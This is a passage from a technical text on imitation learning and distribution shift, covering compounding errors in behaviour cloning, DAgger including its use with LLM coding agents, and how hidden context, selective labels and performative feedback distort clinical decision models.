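Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, sketch a finer version. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the car is completely lost from then on, it loses T − t + 1 steps, counting step t. Summing over t gives an expected loss of 4.9 for the same figures, about half the bound. The formula for a 2006 example by Kääriäinen gives nearly the same number, about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps. In that example, a model predicts each item in a sequence from the item before it. During training the earlier item is always correct, but in use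 it is the model's own last output, as with the brake pedal.

The bound depends on whether ε is the error in the expert's states or in the learner's own. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the original theorem with ε as the error in the expert's states. Spencer and colleagues print the same theorem with the error in the learner's own states. That version is true but weak. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, a model that errs at rate ε in its own states makes Tε mistakes by definition, and no quadratic term arises. Spencer and colleagues probably made a slip in the wording, since their later theorem about cloning uses the error on the expert's demonstrations. The error on held-out records is an error in the expert's states, so a test score comes with only the quadratic guarantee.

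Ross and colleagues prove a better bound for an error rate in the learner's own states. Start with a run in which the expert takes every action. Let the learner take the first action, then the first two, and so on until it takes all T. Each change replaces one expert action, after which the expert takes over again. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. Each replacement then adds at most u times the chance of a wrong action, and the sum is

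J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

On a wide road, an expert can bring a drifting car back within a few steps, so u is small. The bound is 0.1 if u = 1 and 0.5 if u = 5. On a cliff road, one wrong turn may ruin every later step, so u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic in T again.

The linear bound therefore requires both that an expert could recover from the model's mistakes and that the model acts like the expert after making them. Records of good driving contain few examples of how an expert recovers.

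### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to collect those examples:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's recorded runs.
2. Let the current policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
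5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for several rounds, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds the policy may perform so badly that it reaches states that later versions never will. The algorithm therefore lets the expert take some of the actions during data collection, and reduces the expert's share towards zero over successive rounds. Ross and colleagues report that the simplest schedule, in which the expert takes every action in the first round and the policy takes every action after that, often works best.

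If each round contains unlimited driving, roughly uT rounds are enough for at least one of the policies to satisfy the linear bound, up to a constant. The ε in that bound is the average error of the best single policy on all the states collected. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds needed for the guarantee grows with u²T². For T = 100 and u = 1, that is on the order of 10,000 rounds. Even with one 100-step run per round, the expert would have to make about a million decisions.

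Practical projects use far fewer rounds, but the labelling is still laborious. Spencer and colleagues object that a person has to make quick steering decisions for a car that does not respond to them, which is hard to do well. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, used a variant in which someone picks the moment each failed run began to go wrong and an expert corrects the run from there. They ran three rounds of 40 corrections each on a simulated assembly task, and had to repeat them for every setting of the robot's controller. Because this required manual work, they tried only 5 settings instead of the 15 in their other experiments.

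DAgger's guarantee is also relative to the expert's own performance, J(π*), which includes whatever the expert does badly. An expert who has never let a car drift half off the road may not be good at saying how to steer it back.

Asking the expert does not help in every task. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that with N expert runs and |S| possible states, every method does worse than the expert by at least order |S|T²/N in some task, even if it can question the expert during N runs of its own. Behaviour cloning already achieves that rate when the expert is deterministic (always takes the same action in the same state). In the worst tasks, a learner that enters an unfamiliar state cannot get back, so DAgger's advantage comes from the learner being able to recover. Rajaraman and colleagues also show that the gap falls to order |S|T^(3/2)/N or better for a learner that knows exactly how each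 action changes the state, because it can work out which actions lead back to familiar states.

### Spencer's three regimes

Practitioners have often found that behaviour cloning works well despite the quadratic bound. Spencer and colleagues explain this by dividing tasks into three regimes based on two conditions. The first is whether the model is well specified, meaning it can represent the expert's policy. The second is whether the expert visited every state that the model will reach. If the model reaches no state more than C times as often as the expert did, the importance weights for this shift are at most C.

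| Regime | Model can represent the expert's policy | Expert visits every state the model reaches | Bound on the extra cost of cloning | What can bring it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Near zero with enough data | More demonstrations |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, with weights up to C | The smaller of TCuε and T²ε | A simulator and the old demonstrations |
| Hard | No | No | T²ε | New answers from the expert |

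For the car with T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 1, a weight limit of C = 5 gives a cloning bound of 0.5. Once C reaches 100, the bound is 10 again.

In the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues propose correcting the shift without querying the expert again. Ordinary weighting needs a sample of the new inputs, but here those inputs depend on the policy, which depends on the weights. They use a simulator to get around this circularity. The simplest version trains a separate policy for each time step, running the earlier ones in the simulator to find which states the next one will face. Another version uses one policy for the whole task and alternates between updating the policy and the correction until both converge. Under varying assumptions, the performance gap with the expert falls to order Tε.

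Inverse reinforcement learning also relies on interacting with the environment. It infers a reward from the expert's behaviour and trains the learner by trial and error to obtain it. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) explains that in the worst case the learner has to explore every possible path, so efficient versions start its practice runs from states in the expert's demonstrations.

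Spencer and colleagues speculate that the Goldilocks regime is common in real applications. They found that the benchmarks in recent imitation research all belonged to the easy regime, where plain cloning gave excellent results. A high score on them is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will drive a car in traffic. Imitating people rarely fits the easy regime exactly, because of hidden context. That leaves the other two regimes, and a builder who has only the demonstrations cannot tell which applies.

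### Causal confusion or covariate shift

De Haan and colleagues offered a different explanation of the braking problem in 2019. They argued that a cloned policy fails because it misidentifies the causes of the expert's actions. The driver brakes because of the light, but the model learns to predict braking from the previous braking. Their main evidence was that a model could drive worse when given more information, such as its own history. They proposed finding the true causes by intervention.

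Spencer and colleagues agree that the failure reported by de Haan and colleagues occurs, but reject the explanation that a confounder causes it. A confounder is a variable that affects both the input and the decision and so creates a misleading association between them. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the supposed confounder was the previous state and action, which the model could observe. If the input includes every relevant variable, the data are unlimited and the demonstrations cover every state, behaviour cloning recovers the expert's policy, and the previous action influences the model no more than it influenced the expert. On this view, too little data or too simple a model leaves some error, concentrated in the few moments when the driver changes pedals, and feedback turns that error into a covariate shift.

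The disagreement depends largely on whether the model's input is complete. Spencer and colleagues concede that de Haan and colleagues would be right if there were an unobserved confounder, and that even infinite data would not help in that case. All variables were visible in the disputed experiments, and Spencer and colleagues have the better argument there. But a human driver may brake because of a sound or a remembered road sign that no camera recorded, and the causal explanation is a serious possibility for such records.

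The two diagnoses suggest different remedies. If the previous action is a false cause, a builder should remove it, but if the problem is too little data, the builder can keep the history and collect more demonstrations, which should make it useful. Zeng and colleagues provide some evidence for the second view. They trained simulated robots to attach a table leg, using a scripted expert that paused and followed hidden plans. With 200 demonstrations, policies with a long history did poorly if they replanned after every few actions. With 1,000, the best policies had a long history and replanned often. They succeeded in 93.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 90.6 per cent for the best policy with only two frames of history. This was a single task, however, and a few of the script's hidden variables may have been impossible to infer from any history.

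### Log loss and the length of the task

The quadratic bound takes the error rate ε as given. It does not say how many demonstrations are necessary to reach that rate. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied the second question for models trained with the log loss. They assume that the expert's policy is among the |Π| candidate policies, which is the condition of the easy regime. If the expert is deterministic and the model uses the same parameters at every step, the extra cost after n demonstrations is at most of order

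T log|Π| / n

The earlier analysis gave T² log|Π| / n. Ignoring constants, with T = 100, 1,000 candidates and 10,000 demonstrations, the earlier formula gives 6.9 and the new one gives 0.069.

The older analysis bounded the error at a single step and then multiplied it by the horizon twice. Foster and colleagues analyze whole runs instead. Because the log loss of a run is the sum of its losses at every step, a policy that gives a low probability to even one of the expert's actions has a high total loss. A longer demonstration therefore tests each candidate policy more often, which offsets the additional chances to make a mistake. The gain disappears if the model has separate parameters for each step, because a longer task then has more parameters to learn.

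In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner imitated programs trained by reinforcement learning. The gap between the learner's performance and the expert's, adjusted for the number of steps in the task, stayed the same or shrank slightly as the number of steps grew. The number of steps also made little difference in simplified tests on text generation, though those results were less clear.

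Foster and colleagues also prove that questioning the expert as DAgger does cannot improve on log-loss cloning in this setting without further assumptions. This result strongly favors cloning, but it applies least well to human experts. For stochastic experts, who may act differently in the same state, the quadratic dependence is unavoidable in the worst case, and only a condition similar to recoverability restores the linear rate. Even a driver who follows a strict rule looks stochastic to the model if the rule depends on context the model cannot see. Foster and colleagues expect that the instability of cloning and the benefits of questioning the expert are real in practice, and they think the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain them.

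### Steering angles and exponential errors

All of these bounds suit discrete actions, such as braking or accelerating, where a model can match the expert exactly. A steering angle is continuous, so a learned policy will almost always be off by a fraction of a degree. If every mismatch counts as an error, ε is close to 1 and the T²ε bound has no practical use.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, for some tasks with continuous actions, a model's error in use exceeds its error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. For example, if each step enlarges a deviation by 10 per cent, a one-millimetre deviation grows to about 14 metres after 100 steps.

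This can happen even in a stable system, where the effect of a disturbance dies away quickly if nobody reacts to it. In the proof, the learner faces two possible systems, each with a matching expert, and the demonstrations are not enough to determine which pair is real. Each expert's corrections keep their own system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either expert. Any smooth policy the learner chooses reacts to small deviations in a way that amplifies them in at least one of the systems. In a simulation of a similarly constructed system, sending no control signal led to smaller final errors than any of the learned policies.

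The theorem covers every method that learns only from expert runs and produces a smooth policy, either deterministic or with the same random noise in every state. It does not rule out that more complex policies could avoid the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that cloning avoids it if the expert's runs vary enough around the usual course. If the system itself can be unstable, as with a bicycle, no policy or algorithm helps in the worst case without such varied data or further interaction.

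*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies that robotics researchers already use. In action chunking, the policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries them out without observing the state in between. If the system is stable by itself, small errors fade during the chunk because the policy cannot react to them wrongly. Many robot arms meet this condition because a fast built-in controller moves the arm to the position the policy specifies.

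The other remedy is to add random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations. A driver whose car is nudged slightly at random has to keep steering back, so the records include corrections that a perfect run would not. Zhang and colleagues prove that this prevents exponential growth in error even if the system is unstable without control, as long as the expert can stabilise it. The expert does not have to answer questions about the learner's states, so the whole dataset can come from one session. In a simulation of a running robot, noise did about as well as the more elaborate iterative methods. With a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse because the learned policy's runs were so poor.

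### When the expert remembers more than the model

Zeng and colleagues doubt that preventing compounding errors is the main benefit of carrying out long chunks. Human demonstrators remember what they have just done, while most robot policies receive only the last one or two camera frames. If a person pauses before gripping an object, a policy with two frames can't tell how long the pause has lasted. It may pause again at every decision and never grip the object. A long chunk can avoid this by committing the policy to the whole movement.

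To separate the explanations, they trained policies on four simulated tasks and varied how many of 15 predicted actions the robot carried out before taking a new observation. Policies trained on human demonstrations did best with an intermediate number. Policies trained on a scripted expert that used no more history than the policy could see did best when the robot took a new observation after every action. When they added pauses and hidden plans to one of the scripts, carrying out more actions between observations helped again.

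Compounding errors had a clear effect only with 100 demonstrations, where even the policy that imitated the memoryless script did best with chunks of four actions. From 200 demonstrations on, more data barely changed the best chunk length. For the policy that imitated the expert with hidden plans, the three rounds of corrections did not noticeably change the best length either, and the policy still repeated its approach movements or stood idle. The corrections came from an expert with the same hidden plans, so they may even have reinforced the ambiguity.

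These tests of compounding errors used one of the four tasks, and they do not contradict the theorems of Zhang and colleagues, which concern worst cases. They do show a limit of DAgger that the linear bound can obscure, which is that new expert answers cover the states the learner visits but do not supply information missing from its input. If the same frames require different actions depending on what happened ten seconds earlier, ε stays large even in familiar states.

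### Language models that act over many turns

A language model that works as a coding agent creates its own inputs too. When it searches a codebase, edits a file or runs a test, the action and its result become part of the text it uses to choose its next action. Developers often train such agents by supervised fine-tuning on recorded runs of a stronger agent, which is behaviour cloning. An agent that edits the wrong file early on may then have a history unlike any in those runs.

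In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), Li, Qiang and colleagues applied DAgger to this problem. The students were two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. All training tasks came from SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming problems with tests that check the solutions. At each turn, either the student or the teacher was chosen at random to act, and the teacher's share of turns fell during training. Whichever model acted, the teacher recorded what it would do, and the student trained on those answers. In a second variant, named after the AggreVaTe algorithm, the student acted alone for the first part of each run and the teacher finished it.

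Li and colleagues compared these methods with supervised fine-tuning, with reinforcement learning and with on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student produces the whole run, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token, a word or part of a word, that the student wrote. Training then reduces the reverse KL divergence,

Σ π(a) log[π(a) / π_teacher(a)]

where the sum runs over possible tokens a. The penalty is large when the student gives a high probability to tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. The student thus learns in its own states, as in DAgger, but it has to produce them without help. A weak student often fails early in a long task, so the teacher spends much of its effort on hopeless runs. The method also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which developers of closed models often do not release. DAgger needs only the teacher's chosen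 actions.

The table gives the percentage of problems each student solved, on 100 problems that Li and colleagues held back from SWE-Gym and on 466 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a separate collection:

| Training method | 4B, held back | 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 8B, held back | 8B, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 5.0 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.0 | 11.6 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
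| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0 | 22.9 | 12.0 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 16.0 | 23.4 | 16.0 | 26.2 |
| DAgger | 17.0 | 27.3 | 19.0 | 29.8 |
| AggreVaTe variant | 16.0 | 24.5 | 17.0 | 27.3 |

DAgger came first in every column, but some of the margins are small. On the 100 held-back problems, one percentage point is one problem. On SWE-bench Verified, each percentage has a standard error of about two points, so the smaller model's 3.9-point lead over on-policy distillation is not conclusive alone. It is more credible because the order was the same for both model sizes. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less even because that method trained on a subset of 293 problems, while the others had 2,338 available.

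Li and colleagues also tested the covariate-shift explanation more directly. They let the 4B student work on 100 problems and computed its reverse KL divergence from the teacher in the states it reached. Under supervised fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. Later in training, the student that learned only from the teacher's runs thus became less like the teacher in the states it reached itself, as the theory of compounding errors predicts.

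Li and colleagues also had another language model sort the failures by type. They report that 44.3 per cent of the runs in which the distilled student submitted nothing ended in a repetitive loop, much like the car that keeps braking. But the student submitted nothing in only 1.5 per cent of cases, or about seven problems, so the 44.3 per cent represents about three runs.

The expert in this experiment was a teacher model, which can answer at every turn of thousands of runs using only computation. This removes the main burden of DAgger, the human expert's labor. A human programmer would have to read the history of each run before every answer. Developers who want to imitate people therefore need as much expert labor as DAgger required for cars, unless they first train a teacher model on human decisions. The student would then also learn the teacher's mistakes about those people.

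## When the circumstances behind the recorded decisions change

Zeng and colleagues' robots struggled when the demonstrator remembered something that the camera frames did not show. The script behind those demonstrations never changed, so the robot lacked the same information in training and in use. But in a hospital, unrecorded circumstances change from month to month, and doctors' decisions about the same chart can change with them.

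### Same chart, sicker patients

Consider all patients who arrive with one particular chart, x. Let u be whether the patient looks very ill at the bedside, which nobody writes down. The doctors admit 90 per cent of those who look very ill and 20 per cent of the others. In the training years, 30 per cent of patients with this chart look very ill, so the admission rate is

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%

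Then a more severe strain of influenza arrives, and the share who look very ill rises to 60 per cent:

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%

The doctors' rule is unchanged, but P(E | x) has changed, so this meets the definition of concept drift. The old model still outputs 0.41 and recommends sending these patients home, although the doctors now admit most of them.

Both sums are averages over the hidden context, Σᵤ P(E | x, u) P(u | x), and the outbreak changes only P(u | x). When u has two values, the admission rate changes by the change in one group's share times the gap between the two groups' admission rates, which here is 0.3 × 70 = 21 percentage points. If the doctors admitted both groups at the same rate, there would be no drift. The risk is therefore greatest for charts where doctors rely heavily on what they see but the chart omits. A hospital could measure that reliance by recording u for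 a few hundred patients.

The admission rate would also be 62 per cent if the share of patients who look very ill had stayed at 30 per cent and the doctors had begun to admit half of the others. The charts and decisions would look the same in both cases.

If the hospital recorded u for everyone, the model could use it. The table shows how often each version of the model would agree with the doctors about patients with this chart:

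| Model | Training years | After the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Without u, unchanged | 59% | 38% |
| Without u, retrained after the outbreak | – | 62% |
| With u, unchanged | 83% | 86% |

If the input includes u, the outbreak causes only a covariate shift, and the model already makes the right recommendation for the additional patients who look very ill. A model retrained without u still makes a single recommendation for all patients with this chart, which is now to admit them. That includes the patients who do not look very ill, four in five of whom the doctors send home.

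### Beds, staff and incentives

The same formula applies to bed capacity, except that doctors who are short of beds compare patients with each other. Suppose 100 patients with this chart arrive each month, and the doctors admit them in order of how ill they look until the beds run out. They admit 40 per cent in a month with 40 beds and 25 per cent in a month with 25, so the patient in 30th place gets a bed only in the first. A model could learn both rates if its input included the number of beds. It still could not predict which patients the doctors would admit, because that depends on how ill each one looks and who else is waiting.

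A change in staffing can change the overall admission rate even if every doctor decides as before. Suppose cautious doctors admit 70 per cent of patients with a given chart, bolder doctors admit 30 per cent, and each group covers half the shifts. The overall rate is 50 per cent. If the cautious doctors later cover three-quarters of the shifts, the overall rate rises to 60 per cent. Here u is the doctor's identity, which is recorded in the staff rota, so this explanation is easy to check.

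Incentives are harder to classify. Suppose a health authority starts to fine hospitals for every patient who waits more than four hours, and doctors respond by admitting borderline patients just before the deadline. If u includes the fine, only the circumstances have changed and the doctors' rule P(E | x, u) is the same as before, but if u leaves it out, the rule itself has changed. With enough in u, including the doctors' own beliefs, any concept drift could count as a change in circumstances, so the distinction is useful only if u is limited to what the hospital could record and give to the model.

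The outbreak and the fine both raise admissions, but only the outbreak raises the share of patients who need hospital care. Suppose 90 per cent of patients who look very ill need hospital care, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The outbreak raises the overall share who need care from 34 to 58 per cent, so recommending more admissions is sensible. The fine leaves that share unchanged, so retraining after it would teach the model to recommend admitting people who do not need a bed.

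### When the learner can work out the context

A learner that acts many times within one task can sometimes infer the hidden context from the results. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied this with a simple game in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. In one version, each episode has five options, one of which is correct. The expert knows which one but still picks another in 20 per cent of steps. The learner sees only a plus or a minus after each choice, and this feedback is wrong 30 per cent of the time. The learner could find the correct option by trying every option often enough.

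A policy that learns only from the expert's recorded games may instead repeat its first choice forever, which Swamy and colleagues call latching. Suppose it picks option 1 at random and gets a minus. A minus has probability 0.3 if option 1 is correct and 0.7 if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that option 1 is correct should fall from 20 per cent to 0.3 / (0.3 + 4 × 0.7), or about 10 per cent.

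In the training data, however, the expert made every choice. An expert picks option 1 with probability 0.8 if it is correct and 0.05 if it is not. The policy treats its own random choice as if the expert had made it, so after the first minus it puts the probability that option 1 is correct at (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.05 × 0.7), or 63 per cent. Each time it picks option 1 again, the odds of option 1 against any other option grow by a factor of 16 × 0.3/0.7, or almost 7, even if the result is another minus. In a simulation with these error rates, the policy was right in only one episode in five after 2,000 steps, no better than chance.

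Cloning worked under a wider range of conditions when the expert made more mistakes, because each action was then weaker evidence about the context. Small changes in the error rates could also make cloning succeed or fail. Learners that practised in the game matched the expert whenever the feedback contained any information. In simulated control tasks, access to the history helped the learners that practised but made the cloned policies worse.

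This remedy works only if the context stays fixed during the episode and affects what the learner observes, and if early mistakes can be reversed. A model that makes one recommendation per patient cannot learn about full wards this way. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who hears car horns when the dataset contains only images. Its algorithm uses a diagram of causes and effects to determine whether imitation is possible.

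### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

The builders of an imitation model know the doctors' decision, E, for every patient, but they may learn the outcome, Y, for only some patients. The hospital can find out whether a patient the doctors sent home came back seriously ill, but nobody learns what would have happened at home to a patient they admitted. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the expert's decision determines which outcomes become known.

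Of every 1,000 patients with chart x in the training years, the doctors send home 590: 30 who look very ill and 560 who do not. With the needs assumed above, 83 of these 590 patients need hospital care, or 14 per cent, compared with 34 per cent of all 1,000. After the outbreak, 86 of the 380 patients sent home need hospital care, or 23 per cent, while the figure for all patients with the chart rises to 58 per cent. A hospital that estimated the risk from the patients it sent home would underestimate both the risk and its increase. Importance weights based on the chart cannot correct this, since all these patients have the same chart.

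Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced the problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail decisions in New York City. Judges there decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home, and only released defendants can fail to appear in court. A model trained on released defendants may be wrong about the jailed ones, because something the judges saw in the courtroom may have led them to jail those people.

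To get around this, they relied on some judges being more lenient than others and on cases reaching judges more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers can take the 90 whom the lenient judges released, whose outcomes are on record, and let the model choose 10 of them to jail. They can then compare the outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the 80 whom the strict judges released. This comparison doesn't require outcomes for jailed defendants, but it can only test rules stricter than the lenient judges' own.

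The model did better than the strict judges in this kind of comparison. A separate simulation, which had to estimate outcomes for jailed defendants, found that using the model could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent at the same jailing rate.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions, and found that following it would have produced better results than the judges' own decisions did. This suggests that much of what the judges reacted to outside the file was noise. Averaging over hidden context can therefore make an imitation model more accurate than its experts, but it does harm in the emergency department example, where a patient's appearance is a good guide to their needs.

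### Test orders and discharge codes

Experts also determine what the chart contains. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2021) note in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* that clinicians may choose not to measure every value at each visit. Developers can give the model an extra input that indicates whether a value was measured. This often improves prediction because doctors tend to order a test when they are worried.

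Suppose the doctors order a blood test for 80 per cent of patients who look very ill and 10 per cent of the others. For simplicity, suppose also that the result does not affect admission. Among tested patients with chart x, 77 per cent look very ill and the doctors admit 74 per cent. Among untested patients with the same chart, they admit 26 per cent. The test order partly records u, and using it raises the model's agreement with the doctors from 59 to 74 per cent.

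Then the hospital starts testing everyone on arrival. The model now recommends admission for every patient with this chart, but the doctors still admit 41 per cent, so agreement falls to 41 per cent. The new laboratory routine caused this drop, since neither the patients nor the way doctors decide about admission changed.

Chen and colleagues explain that modelling the reasons for missing values can keep a model stable when those reasons change between hospitals or over time. Filling in typical values instead is unsafe if the values are missing because of something unrecorded, such as the patient's appearance.

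Labels can also depend on record-keeping. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained separate models for acute kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at each of two German hospitals, using more than 180,000 cases per hospital. The delirium and sepsis labels came from diagnosis codes that staff assigned at discharge, while the kidney injury labels came from an algorithm that applies standard criteria to laboratory values. A discharge code is a recorded human judgment, although the models predicted the conditions rather than a doctor's next decision.

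At the community hospital, training used data from 2009 to 2017 and testing used data from 2018 to 2021:

| Condition | Source of the label | Cases with the condition, 2018 → 2021 | Alert rate, 2018 → 2021 | Area under the curve, 2018 → 2021 | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | Algorithm | 14.6% → 17.6% | 22.4% → 26.6% | 0.905 → 0.907 | Stable |
| Delirium | Discharge code | 2.2% → 2.6% | 10.8% → 15.4% | 0.976 → 0.962 | Shifted |
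| Sepsis | Discharge code | 1.7% → 1.7% | 11.9% → 17.2% | 0.963 → 0.956 | Shifted |

The models ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but for delirium and sepsis the higher predicted probabilities no longer matched the observed frequencies. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suggest, without testing it directly, that the labels may explain the difference, since coding policies can change while criteria based on laboratory values are more stable. To test whether delirium and sepsis shifted because they had fewer cases, they shrank the kidney data and reduced the share of kidney cases, but neither change produced a shift.

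Results from the other hospital, a heart and diabetes centre, weaken the case for their hypothesis. It used discharge codes too, yet calibration did not evidently shift for delirium and shifted only slightly for sepsis. The hypothesis could still be right if coding changed at only one hospital, but the study has no record of such a change. The practical effect was also small. A decision analysis that weighed correct alerts against false ones found no significant difference between years at either hospital.

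The heart centre's older data contain clearer evidence of a labelling change. Recorded delirium became much more common while staff made extensive efforts to recognise and treat it. The researchers attributed the low earlier figures to mislabelling and excluded cases from before 2017. A model trained on the older records would have learned from many patients whose delirium nobody had coded.

Alerts at the community hospital became more frequent for all three conditions, including kidney injury. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think this is probably because patient records contained more observations each year. More documentation can therefore raise a patient's score even if the patient is no sicker.

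### The model becomes part of the context

When a hospital starts using a model, the way staff use it affects the data. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, describe a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 that number rose to 136 because the centre had begun to apply the model to a much broader group of patients, though it was still about 22 in the original group.

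A model's recommendations can also change the decisions that later serve as its training labels. For chart x, the model recommends sending the patient home. If the doctors follow this recommendation in 30 per cent of cases regardless of how the patient looks, and decide for themselves in the rest, the admission rate falls from 41 to 29 per cent. The hospital then retrains the model on these decisions and finds that the model's recommendations match the doctors' decisions more often than before.

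The table continues the example for two more rounds. It assumes that doctors start each round with the habits of the last one and defer in another 30 per cent of cases:

| | Admission rate | Agreement between model and doctors | Doctors' decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 41% | 59% | 76% |
| First round | 29% | 71% | 73% |
| Second round | 20% | 80% | 71% |
| Third round | 14% | 86% | 70% |

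If this continued, the doctors would eventually send everyone with this chart home. Agreement would reach 100 per cent, and 66 per cent of decisions would be correct. If deferring does not change the doctors' habits, the process stops after the first round.

Deference can also improve decisions. If the doctors deferred to the model only about patients who do not look very ill, fewer patients would occupy beds they don't need. Agreement would rise to 63 per cent and correctness to 80 per cent. A rise in agreement after deployment is therefore poor evidence about the quality of either the model or the doctors.

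Retraining on these decisions repeats the error of the latching policy, because it treats the model's own output as an expert's independent choice. The hospital can avoid much of this by having doctors enter a provisional decision before they see the recommendation, or by hiding the recommendation for randomly chosen patients.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such feedback in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. The distribution of the data collected while a model is in use then depends partly on the model's parameters θ, so they write it as D(θ). Each round of retraining chooses θₜ₊₁ to minimise the average loss on data from D(θₜ).

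A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped produce gives the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model's parameters θ, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change.

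Suppose the hospital shows doctors the probability θ instead of a yes-or-no recommendation, and they partly adjust to it. Their admission rate for chart x becomes 0.7q + 0.3θ, where q is the rate at which they would admit without the model. For a model that minimises the squared difference between θ and the decision, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.3, so retraining converges to θ = q. When the outbreak raises q from 41 to 62 per cent, the recorded rate is 56 per cent at first, then 60 and 61 per cent after the next two retrainings. The model's influence slows the correction but does not prevent it. With yes-or-no advice, the admission rate instead moved away from the doctors' unaided judgment.

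A stable model does not necessarily have the lowest loss in use. At q = 0.41, the stable output has an average squared loss of 0.242. An output of 0.34 would reduce the loss to 0.240, because it would lead doctors to send more patients home, which would make their decisions slightly easier to predict. A builder who selected models by their loss in use could therefore choose one because of its influence on doctors.

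Models that predict outcomes can have the opposite problem. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40 per cent risk of dying without extra care, and the hospital gives that care whenever the predicted risk exceeds 30 per cent. If the care halves the risk, 20 of them die. Retraining on these records lowers the predicted risk to 20 per cent because they reflect the effect of the care. The hospital then stops giving the extra care, and 40 of the next 100 such patients die.

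Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated loops of this kind in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, using about 130,000 intensive-care admissions. They set the alert threshold to catch 90 per cent of deaths. After one round of use and retraining, a model for predicting death lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity, the share of survivors for whom it raises no alert. The size of the loss depends on assumptions about how often doctors act on alerts and how well the treatment works, and hospitals rarely know either in advance.

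Davis and colleagues list biased feedback after deployment as an open problem, and one of their examples shows why it is hard to detect. For a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions may have begun to fall in the last year of their data. Better care or worse calibration could explain the fall.

### Endoscopists working without AI

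Hiding the recommendation from doctors for some patients gives clean labels only if the doctors decide those cases as they would have before the model was introduced. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that they may not. It studied four Polish centres that introduced a system for marking possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The system was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others.

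The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in about the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre after its introduction. The 19 endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. It fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower.

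Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who come to rely on the system become less focused when it is off. Their study was observational, however, and the patients also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers could adjust for age and sex but not for every other difference between patients, and they had no recorded reason for the examination in 37 per cent of cases. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also mentions time trends and the season as possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani also cautions against attributing the fall to AI alone.

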